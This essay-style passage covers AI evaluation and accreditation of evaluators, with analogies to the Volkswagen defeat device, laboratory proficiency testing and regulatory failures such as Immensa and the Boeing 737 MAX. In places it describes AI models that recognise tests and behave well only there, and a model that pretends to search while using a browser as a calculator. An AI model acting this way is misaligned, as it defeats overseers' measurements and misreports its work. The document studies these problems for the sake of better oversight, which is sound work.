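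*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that, on five routes, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. When the researchers ran the two Volkswagens through the standard cycle in California's certification laboratory, both passed, emitting about half the limit or less.

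The laboratory results were consistent over two runs for the Jetta and three for the Passat, so more runs would only have made a misleading result more precise. A short road test could also have missed the problem. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km, the Passat averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on some flat stretches in cruise control.

The cars contained software that detected the emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software used clues that included steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

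The researchers published their report in May 2014. The ICCT informed the EPA and its Californian counterpart, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), and alerted Volkswagen. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts that the two agencies investigated and demanded an explanation, and that in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September, 16 months after the report. CARB then told manufacturers that it would use enhanced testing on modern diesels.

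Nobody designed the road study to catch cheating, and serendipity played a major role, according to CAFEE's slides. Volkswagen added its software on purpose, but an AI model could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### Secret tests, random checks and deployment data

Keeping test items secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still recognise the format. Two of the evaluations in Williams and colleagues' study were private, and GPT-5.2 still identified about 99% of their transcripts as tests. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes also removing descriptions of evaluations from training data, though the case for this is still mostly conceptual. Secrecy also doesn't correct for selection, because the version that scores best out of 100 on a secret test will still look better than it is.

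Using the expensive evaluation at random mainly deters gaming. Suppose a lottery sends one model in ten to the toxicology panel after the developer has finalized the model and reported its cheap score. A developer who games ten releases has a 65% chance of being checked at least once. If the panel always detects gaming, a penalty more than ten times the gain makes gaming unprofitable. The lottery also covers models with good cheap scores, which are the least likely to get an expensive evaluation under OpenAI's current arrangement.

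A lottery can't deter honest mistakes, and nine in ten models are still released without the expensive evaluation. The lottery also fails if that evaluation has the same weakness as the cheap one. The EPA was already testing a few dozen vehicles a year and had found nothing wrong with the Volkswagens. Likewise, a panel that reads only conversations the model can recognise as tests will miss a model that behaves well only in tests.

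Developers can also use one grader in training and keep another for certification. If the model learns to exploit the first grader's quirks, the second should reveal this, unless it has the same quirks, as another AI judge might.

Separation also fails if the developer keeps submitting versions until one passes. Suppose the certification test wrongly passes an unsafe version 5% of the time. If the developer submits 20 unsafe versions and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A certificate should therefore state how many versions the developer submitted.

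Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in deployment is the closest equivalent to driving the car on the road. Williams and colleagues approximate this comparison before release by taking real conversations with an older model, removing the last answer and having the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real traffic.

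Their forecasts were useful but uneven. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. It was closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix.

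The same AI graders scored both the simulated and real conversations, so the comparison can't reveal violations that the graders miss in both. It also can't show what people will ask once a model has new abilities, because the old conversations don't contain those requests. A simulation can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

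Outsiders also usually can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead. Predictions based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes another approach, in which six outside evaluators will work within OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the limits of their access.

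## What does accreditation add, and who would accredit AI evaluators?

Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer missed or preferred not to look for, but most readers of their reports can't tell whether the evaluators are any good. Similarly, a baker can't inspect the laboratory that certified the technician's calibration weight. The baker relies on accreditation, in which an authoritative body formally recognises that a laboratory is competent to do specified tests.

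### How a laboratory gets accredited

Most accredited testing and calibration laboratories work under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard last revised in 2017. It requires them to be impartial, employ competent staff, choose suitable methods, evaluate measurement uncertainty, and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks whether they meet these requirements.

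The accreditation body's assessors read the laboratory's procedures, then visit and watch technicians carry out tests. They also pick a few old reports and trace each one back to the original readings, the instrument's calibration certificate and the training record of the person who used it. If they find a fault, the laboratory has to correct it. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to grant accreditation.

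In the toxicology example, an assessor could pick one published violation rate and ask for the conversations, the panel's verdicts, the exact version of the judge and the calculation. This might reveal problems that a statistician who saw only the final figures would miss. Engineers might have tuned the judge on the same 500 conversations they used to estimate its error rates, or the developer might have submitted 20 versions of the model and reported only the one that passed.

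Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, which prohibits them from selling the kinds of tests they accredit and requires them to reassess each laboratory at least every two years. No higher body certifies them, so they check one another. In a peer evaluation, a team from other accreditation bodies reviews one body's records and watches its assessors inspect a laboratory.

Accreditation bodies that qualify can join a mutual recognition arrangement, which the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation set up in 2000. Members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, so a manufacturer can often test a product once and sell it in several countries. The arrangement doesn't bind governments, so a regulator can still reject a foreign laboratory's results. But a similar arrangement for AI could spare developers from repeating a hazardous biology evaluation in every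 country that requires one.

### What an accreditation covers

An accreditation covers only the tests named in its scope. The scope lists what the laboratory tests, what it measures, by which method and over what range. Calibration laboratories also list the smallest uncertainty they can achieve. No AI evaluator has to write one yet, but an entry for the toxicology example might look like this:

| Part of the scope | Entry |
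|---|---|
| Systems | Chat models without tools, in English |
| Property measured | Share of conversations with dangerous help on toxic chemicals |
| Method | A named version of the judge and rubric, corrected with 500 panel verdicts on the model being tested |
| Range | Violation rates from 2% to 10% |
| Uncertainty | 0.7 percentage points at a rate of 3.5% |

The evaluator couldn't claim accreditation for a test in Polish, a test of an AI agent or an estimate of 0.1%. A scope this exact would also lapse whenever the evaluator changed the judge. ISO/IEC 17011 allows flexible scopes, under which a laboratory may change its methods within agreed limits if assessors have approved the way it validates changes. AI evaluators would probably need a flexible scope. The assessors would approve a procedure for recalibrating new judges, but they might not examine a particular judge until their next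 visit, and the evaluator could have replaced it by then.

An accreditation body attests that a laboratory is competent at the tests in its scope, but not that each result is correct, because its assessors see only a small sample of the work. Even a correct result can mislead, as the laboratory results for the two Volkswagens did.

Accreditation also does not settle whether a test is worth doing. A laboratory that designs its own method has to validate it, and assessors check the evidence, but the laboratory chooses the use for which it validates the method. An evaluator could get a biology test accredited purely as a measure of how well a model answers questions about laboratory protocols.

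### Proficiency tests and the z-score

Assessors mostly look at how a laboratory works. To check its results, they also look at proficiency tests, which ISO/IEC 17025 expects laboratories to take where suitable ones exist. An organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and compares each result with an assigned value:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / permitted spread

The permitted spread is a standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score of 3 or more in either direction is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is a warning.

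The 2026 HbA1c sample had a target of 6.34%, and the laboratories' results had a standard deviation of 0.16 points. If an organiser used that standard deviation as the permitted spread, a laboratory that reported 6.90% would score (6.90 − 6.34) / 0.16 = 3.5 and would have to find out what went wrong. A laboratory that reported 6.60% would pass with a score of 1.6, even though its result is above the 6.5% threshold for diagnosing diabetes and the target is below it. A satisfactory score shows that a laboratory is about as accurate as the organiser expects, which may not be accurate enough for a particular decision.

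A single round can also miss a biased laboratory. If a laboratory's results are too high by two permitted spreads on average, with a standard deviation of one, it will get an unsatisfactory score only about 16% of the time, so organisers repeat the tests. They also have to choose the assigned value carefully, because if they use the participants' average, they won't notice an error that most participants share, as happened with the English HbA1c laboratories.

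### Joint tests by government AI institutes

The closest equivalent for AI is a series of joint tests by government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. In one exercise, the institutes tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the work to build better, shared ways of testing agents, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

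The joint tests resemble proficiency tests because several organisations work on the same problem and can compare results, but they belong to an earlier stage, when the method is still being developed. Chemists at that stage send a method to several laboratories and count disagreement against the method. By the time they run a proficiency test, they have settled on what a good result looks like, so they count disagreement against the laboratory. The joint tests could become proficiency tests if somebody assigned a value, set a permitted spread and gave each institute a score.

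One complication with AI is that the organiser has to make sure every participant receives the same item, which is easy to overlook with software. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which the same institutes completed in July, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has quantized it. The organiser would probably have to host a single copy for everyone.

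More seriously, an unusual result may be the best one. Suppose ten evaluators test a model on 100 hacking tasks. Nine get it to solve about 40, and the tenth, with better prompts and tools, gets it to solve 60. If the assigned value is 40 and the permitted spread is 5, the tenth evaluator has a z-score of 4, which is unsatisfactory, even though it came closest to measuring what the model can do. Each result is only a lower bound on the model's ability, so the average of the ten is a poor estimate of that ability.

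An organiser could avoid this by training a model to hide a skill at a known level, then checking which evaluators find it. The assigned value would come from how the organiser built the model, just as the IFCC's reference laboratories know what is in their calibrators because they mixed them. This test might not show which evaluators can find abilities that nobody planted. To test grading, the organiser need only send every evaluator the same saved conversations and compare their verdicts with those of several expert panels.

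### The July 2026 guidance

Accreditation also needs written methods for assessors to check against, and the institutes' guidance supplies some. It says evaluators should record the model's version and provider, the code and the settings, keep full logs from both the model and the judge, and report uncertainty. They should also adjust prompts and settings on one set of test items and get the final result from a separate set, typically 20–30% of the total. The guidance lists failing to separate the two among the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. Wahi's judge of code quality shows why the separation matters. An assessor could check from saved files whether evaluators had followed all of these practices.

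The guidance is less definite about AI judges. Evaluators should validate a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, and may use several judges or prediction-powered inference. But the guidance doesn't set a sample size or a maximum error, so an evaluator who compared 20 verdicts and one who compared 2,000 could both claim to have followed it. It mostly lists what evaluators "should" do or "consider", whereas an accreditation standard has to contain requirements that a laboratory can fail to meet.

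It also covers only automated tests, mainly of capability. It leaves out red-teaming, agent evaluations, expert assessments, human uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It therefore excludes nearly every expensive evaluation that a developer might use as a reference, as well as the toxicology judge, which measures a tendency. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the institutes' plans for further guidance, particularly on agents.

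### Five designs for checking the evaluators

The weakest arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's new name for AI), has the nearest deadline. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everyone. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation.

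It also doesn't define what qualifications an independent evaluator needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed in early December to each hire an external auditor by 31 December, with no deadline for the auditor to finish. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place, so they will choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards those auditors would naturally check.

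The European Union is working on the definition that the accord lacks. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers give external evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks, according to Fortune (2026). In July, the European Commission's AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states that evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

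Financial independence will be hard to score if the developer hires the evaluator, and participants suggested changes to those criteria. The EU comes closest to also checking methods, because its code separately requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test. But scoring the evaluator wouldn't establish that a particular evaluation met those requirements.

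Britain has postponed accrediting AI assurance firms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a plan for a market that already had more than 524 companies, though independent firms were a fairly small part of it. As the law firm Burges Salmon explains, the department compared certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. It chose to start with individuals and treat the other two as longer-term goals.

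Under the accreditation option, UKAS would assess firms' competence, impartiality and consistency. The accountancy body ICAEW says the main drawback is that the technical standards UKAS would have to use are few and narrow. The roadmap leaves payment and the choice of evaluator to the market. It dates from the Starmer government, which left office in 2026, so the current government may not follow it.

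UKAS has been developing accreditation for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. These firms check whether a company has suitable policies and follows them. Their certificates could be useful to customers, but certification doesn't involve measuring what a model can do.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and look at the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

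Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme with specialist endorsements and a non-profit "auditor of auditors". This body would resemble the US board that oversees listed companies' accountants, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Auditors would choose their own metrics instead of checking the ones a company had picked. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when any of them stopped being true. Companies would apparently still choose their auditors, though standard contracts would make it harder to shop around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues urge exploring alternatives to having the audited company pay.

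The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits, so that developers would make neither decision. Companies that opt in would pay the clearinghouse fees. The memo recommends private auditors under federal oversight because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent agencies. The weakness of an opt-in scheme is that a developer that expected a bad result could stay out, unless customers, insurers or regulators insisted on an audit.

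| Design | Who pays the evaluator | Who assigns the evaluator | What gets checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | No stated requirements for evaluators or methods |
| EU scoring system | Probably the developer, which also gives free access | Probably the developer | Evaluators, with separate rules for evaluations |
| UK roadmap | The client | The client | Individuals first; processes and firms perhaps later |
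| *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues) | The developer, until someone finds a better model | The developer, under standard terms | Auditors and the quality of their audits |
| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | Developers that opt in, through a common fund | The clearinghouse | Auditors |

Most of these designs focus on the people and organisations doing the evaluation. That would help with dishonest or incompetent evaluators, but an independent and well-qualified evaluator can still use an uncalibrated judge. None of the five sets a maximum error for a cheap test or a schedule for comparing it with an expensive one.

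### Who could do the accrediting

Existing accreditation bodies know how to inspect a laboratory, and their mutual recognition arrangement already works across borders. But they would have to compete with AI developers and evaluators for assessors who understand AI evaluation well enough to notice a bad one. Assurance firms already struggle to hire people with the right mix of skills, according to the trade association techUK.

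Government institutes such as AISI have the skills to accredit evaluators, but they also evaluate models themselves. ISO/IEC 17011 bars an accreditation body from doing the work it accredits, because it would be setting the terms for its competitors and could hardly be neutral about its own methods. The institutes would be better suited to a role like that of NIST and the IFCC's reference laboratories in measurement. They could run the proficiency tests, assign the reference values and lend experts to the accreditation bodies, which would make the accreditation decisions.

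### Is it too early?

The main argument for waiting is that accreditation shows only that an evaluator can run a test properly, which is worth little if nobody knows what the test measures. AISI wrote in February that evaluation science had not yet settled on best practice for AI systems, as opposed to models alone. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes systems that evolve faster than the methods for evaluating them. A standard written now could require evaluators to keep using tests that models have already saturated.

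Accreditation could also give weak tests credibility they haven't earned. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. A developer with an accredited report would find it easier to defend a release, even if the report covered none of the risks that mattered.

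The usual reply is that accreditation can begin with narrow scopes. Britain planned to start narrowly in certifying professionals, probably with AI auditing because it is relatively mature. ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't require a whole field to agree on its methods, so an evaluator could seek accreditation only for running a published benchmark exactly as its designers specified, or for recording whether a model breaks into a given simulated network.

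HbA1c testing offers some support for starting certification early. The NGSP began certifying methods about five years before the IFCC approved its reference procedure, when commercial tests still gave inconsistent results. But American doctors already had the diabetes trial's results as a target for standardisation, and AI evaluators have no equivalent.

Narrow scopes also favour the tests that are easiest to specify, which are mostly the cheap ones. Accreditation would make those tests more repeatable, but it would not show how they relate to an expensive evaluation. Customers may not notice this gap because, as Desai observes, they can mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement.

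Accreditation would better start with the comparison between the cheap and expensive evaluations. ISO/IEC 17025 covers calibration as well as testing, so an evaluator could seek accreditation for calibrating AI judges against expert panels in one subject. It would then issue a certificate for each judge. This scope is narrow, and an organiser could test it. Suppose the organiser sends every evaluator the same judge and the same saved conversations, and several expert panels have put the judge's sensitivity at 85%, with a permitted spread of 3 points. An evaluator that reports 95% gets a z-score of 3.3. Its own panel may well be passing subtle violations that the judge also misses.

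## How have accredited and delegated testing regimes failed?

Accreditation relies on occasional inspections and on laboratories telling inspectors the truth. Such systems have failed in well-documented cases in medicine, policing and aviation, and a badly calibrated instrument was rarely the main cause.

### Paperwork certified instead of the product

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. Before it could sell them, European law required it to hire a notified body, a private organisation authorised to check medical devices. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to audit its quality system. In 2010, the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). PIP became insolvent, so patients sued TÜV.

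TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or tested an implant. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that surprise visits, product tests and a proper review of the records could have exposed the fraud, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that TÜV had no general duty to do any of these things. A notified body had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. But a certifier that never inspects devices or invoices is unlikely to find such evidence. *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that the court agreed that notified bodies exist to protect patients but left national courts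 to decide whether patients could claim damages from them. Those courts had already disagreed. In 2013, a court in Toulon held TÜV liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected similar claims.

The ruling left it unclear whether certifiers still needed to make surprise visits, as Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* pointed out. The EU's medical device regulation, which took effect in 2021, settled the question by requiring at least one every five years, with tests on a sample of devices. At that minimum, a manufacturer that cheats for a single year has about a 20% chance of a surprise visit that year. A fraud that lasted for years, like PIP's, would be much harder to hide.

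An AI auditor would repeat TÜV's mistake by approving a developer's testing policy without running any tests on the model that the public uses.

### Data falsified inside the laboratory

Randox Testing Services in Manchester analysed blood samples for the police, mostly in drug-driving cases. Such laboratories test samples of known concentration alongside the real ones, and reject the batch if the known samples give the wrong result. In January 2017, somebody raised a concern about the data in one drug-driving case, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Coordinated police operation underway to retest manipulated forensic tests*. The company investigated, found that someone had manipulated its quality-control data, and told the police.

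Randox Testing Services says that the accreditation agency missed the manipulation in numerous audits, and that other laboratories and defendants' experts missed it too. The company benefits from making the fraud look hard to spot, but outsiders do seem to have missed it for a long time. The Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *Toxicology tests in court proceedings* treats most of the company's drug tests from 2013 to 2017 as potentially unreliable.

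By December 2018, the police had identified more than 10,500 cases that might be affected, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *National operation to retest manipulated forensic samples continues* (2018). About three quarters were traffic offences, and the rest included violent crimes, sexual offences and unexplained deaths. The outcome changed in at least 90, or about 3%, of the 2,700 cases that officials had fully revisited. Prosecutors dropped 50 of these and magistrates overturned convictions in the other 40.

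This doesn't mean 97% of the original measurements were right, because a driver could be well over the limit even if the first figure was wrong, and some cases didn't depend on the blood test. Retesting was slow because few independent laboratories could do the work. A developer that lost confidence in an AI judge would face the same delay if three toxicologists had to recheck years of the judge's verdicts.

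Greater Manchester Police dropped its investigation of seven suspects in November 2024, citing the volume of material and a lack of funding. The Law Gazette reports a court allegation that suspects at Randox and an earlier company on the same site manipulated data to get accredited quickly and gain an advantage over competitors. If this is true, wanting accreditation gave them a motive for the kind of fraud that accreditation was supposed to prevent.

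England's forensic regulator had no statutory powers to investigate or take enforcement action until July 2022, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's notification 07-2024* (2024). A statutory code of practice followed in October 2023. The former regulator Gary Pugh gave an example of what the new powers could do in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). When he warned police organisations about the risks of estimating a car's speed from security footage, 15 of them stopped doing it immediately. The wider effect is less clear. The number of accredited forensic organisations rose from 71 in 2020 to 92 in 2025, but the share of them that complied with the code barely moved, from 68% to 67%.

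Pugh also told the committee that probably the largest quality failure he dealt with led to the withdrawal of 1,700 drug-driving prosecutions, although the laboratory was, on the face of it, fully accredited. This appears to be the Synlab case, which the Forensic Science Regulator's *Lessons learnt review* describes. Synlab began analysing real cases in April 2019, and 19 months later an expert working for a defendant noticed problems in one batch. Defendants have a strong reason to look for mistakes in a test, but few people outside an AI developer have both that motive and access to the data.

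Among the regulator's later changes, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's notification 06-2024* (2024) requires drug-driving laboratories to calibrate their instruments with reference material from one manufacturer and check them with material from another, or at least from a different batch. If a laboratory used the same faulty batch for both, the check could miss the error, as with the bakery's inaccurate weight.

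### Errors unnoticed while results flowed

In autumn 2021, NHS Test and Trace, the government's Covid testing service in England, used two main tests. People took cheap lateral flow tests at home, and anyone who tested positive could confirm the result with a laboratory PCR test, which officials regarded as the gold standard. A private company, Immensa, owned one of the PCR laboratories, in Wolverhampton.

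Staff at the Immensa laboratory set the machine's threshold for a positive result incorrectly. The laboratory ran 417,000 tests between 2 September and 12 October and reported about 9,000 positives, according to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) report *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*. The agency estimates that other laboratories would have found about 39,000 more, so Immensa was finding only about one infection in five. Many of the people it told were negative had already tested positive at home. The errors may have caused 23 extra deaths, according to a UKHSA analysis mentioned in *Immensa laboratory errors response*, a statement by the IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists.

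The first recorded complaint came from Bristol on 8 September. Over the next two weeks, local officials, testing sites and members of the public reported more people with a positive home test and a negative PCR. Investigators mainly suspected the home tests. They began to focus on the laboratories only after an analysis on 7 October showed that the conflicting results were concentrated in south-west England. Officials suspended Immensa on 12 October, 34 days after the first complaint.

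In this case the cheap procedure was right and the reference was wrong. Disagreement between two tests doesn't show which one has failed, and people naturally blame the one they trust less. An AI developer whose judge suddenly disagreed with its expert panel might retrain the judge even if the disagreement arose because the panel had changed its standards.

Test and Trace circulated a daily report of each laboratory's share of positive results, which could have settled the matter. Immensa's share was below 1% on most days, when about 12% would have been normal for its samples. It then jumped as high as 18.9% in late September. The team that received the figures concentrated on turnaround times and failed samples, because the share of positives also depends on who is being tested. That was a sensible reason not to treat every change as an error, but it didn't justify ignoring a gap this large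 during a wave of complaints.

Immensa had no accreditation from UKAS for this work. The head of UKHSA announced that the laboratory was fully accredited, and UKAS promptly contradicted her, according to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Immensa had applied for accreditation in December 2020, but only for private testing. In August 2021, it removed from the application the type of machine on which the errors later occurred. Its government contracts required accreditation, but instead of enforcing the clause, officials accepted a promise to seek accreditation and used their own audit form with 34 criteria.

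All 34 criteria were marked as approved on 26 August, the same day Immensa submitted a validation report in which the machine had found every positive sample and raised no false alarms. The laboratory started work a week later. UKHSA's investigators couldn't tell whether the validation had been too easy to reveal the bad threshold or whether staff had changed the threshold afterwards. Either way, the perfect score was very little evidence that the next 417,000 tests would be accurate.

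Officials had also missed an earlier warning. In February 2021, during a previous contract, Welsh health officials reported that the laboratory seemed to be finding too many positives among people without symptoms. Test and Trace asked Immensa to look into it and pasted the company's findings into its reply. The Welsh officials sent a more detailed analysis in April, and UKHSA found no record of an answer.

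After October 2021, new laboratories had to be accredited before they could start Covid testing. UKHSA (2022) also described monitoring changes meant to catch similar errors earlier. The effect of these reforms is hard to measure, because investigators had found no other incident this serious among the contracted laboratories even before the changes.

### Customers shopping for a favourable laboratory

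In American states where cannabis is legal, sellers usually have to label it with its potency, measured as the percentage of THC, the main psychoactive ingredient. Stronger cannabis sells for more, so businesses want a high number, and they generally choose and pay the laboratory that tests their product.

Schwabe, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Uncomfortably high*, bought 23 samples of cannabis flower from ten Colorado shops and remeasured their THC, which averaged about 15%. Roughly 70% of the samples were more than 15% weaker than their labels claimed, and three had only half the lowest potency on the label. The study was small and relied on one laboratory's measurements. THC can break down in storage, but that would hardly explain a product with half its stated strength.

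In the *Journal of Cannabis Research*, Michael Zoorob (2021) reported another sign of inflation in data from Nevada and Washington State. The number of products jumped at 20% THC, a figure buyers look for, and natural variation among plants wouldn't explain a cluster just above a round number.

Shopping for laboratories can inflate results even if every laboratory is honest. Suppose five laboratories measure a product that is really 20% THC, each with a random error of about 1 percentage point. If the seller prints the highest result, the printed figure will average about 21.2%. Laboratories with consistently high results will then attract more customers, and strict ones will lose business or become more lenient. A developer could get the same benefit by asking five evaluators for a preliminary opinion and hiring the most favourable one.

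California responded by requiring all its licensed laboratories to measure potency with a standard method from January 2024. Laboratories can no longer blame different methods when their results disagree, but their income still depends on businesses that want high potency results.

### Authority delegated to the manufacturer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them. Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

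In both 737 MAX accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that Boeing had seen the danger years earlier, in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

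The test had worked well, but its result had to pass through people whose employer stood to lose from it. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the FAA's representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

A law passed by Congress in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who represent it, requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and forbids managers from interfering with the representatives' work. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing had reorganised the unit to make interference harder, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate. The FAA still delegates certification work, and in September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for new aircraft again, which it had stopped doing for the 737 MAX in 2019.

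AI developers have even more freedom than Boeing did, because their own employees run most safety evaluations without formally representing a regulator.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

An inquiry can explain what went wrong in one case, but it can't show what would have happened under different rules. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that came close to showing this.

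Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules against cheating were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban anyone who filed a false report.

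Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors could hardly have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

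- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lottery, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges made surprise visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
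- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The accuracy payments depended on an auditor's average difference from the back-checks across many pollutants. This was fairer than punishing single mismatches, because a plant's pollution can change a lot in ten days.

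The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of these control plants, so the researchers could compare reports from both groups of auditors with independent measurements.

| | Control plants | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
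| Excess reported as compliant | 29 points | 5 points |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. If the back-checks were correct and auditors never wrongly reported a violation, the control auditors caught about 35% of violations and those in the new system caught about 86%.

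The control auditors tended to report dust levels between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to stand out. A regulator who saw only the audits might have concluded that plants were carefully keeping their emissions just within the law. The back-checks found no cluster just below the limit, and 59% of their dust readings were over it.

Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the difference wasn't simply due to better auditors joining the new system. That estimate doesn't account for differences in actual pollution. When the researchers compared the same firms' reports directly with back-checks, the improvement was similar in size to the overall one, but too uncertain to rule out chance.

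About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average is sensitive to a few extremely dirty control plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

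The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. This fits how the regulator imposed penalties. It threatened to close or cut off power to fewer than 10% of plants slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of those that exceeded it tenfold. Honest audits changed behaviour mainly at plants the regulator was likely to punish.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

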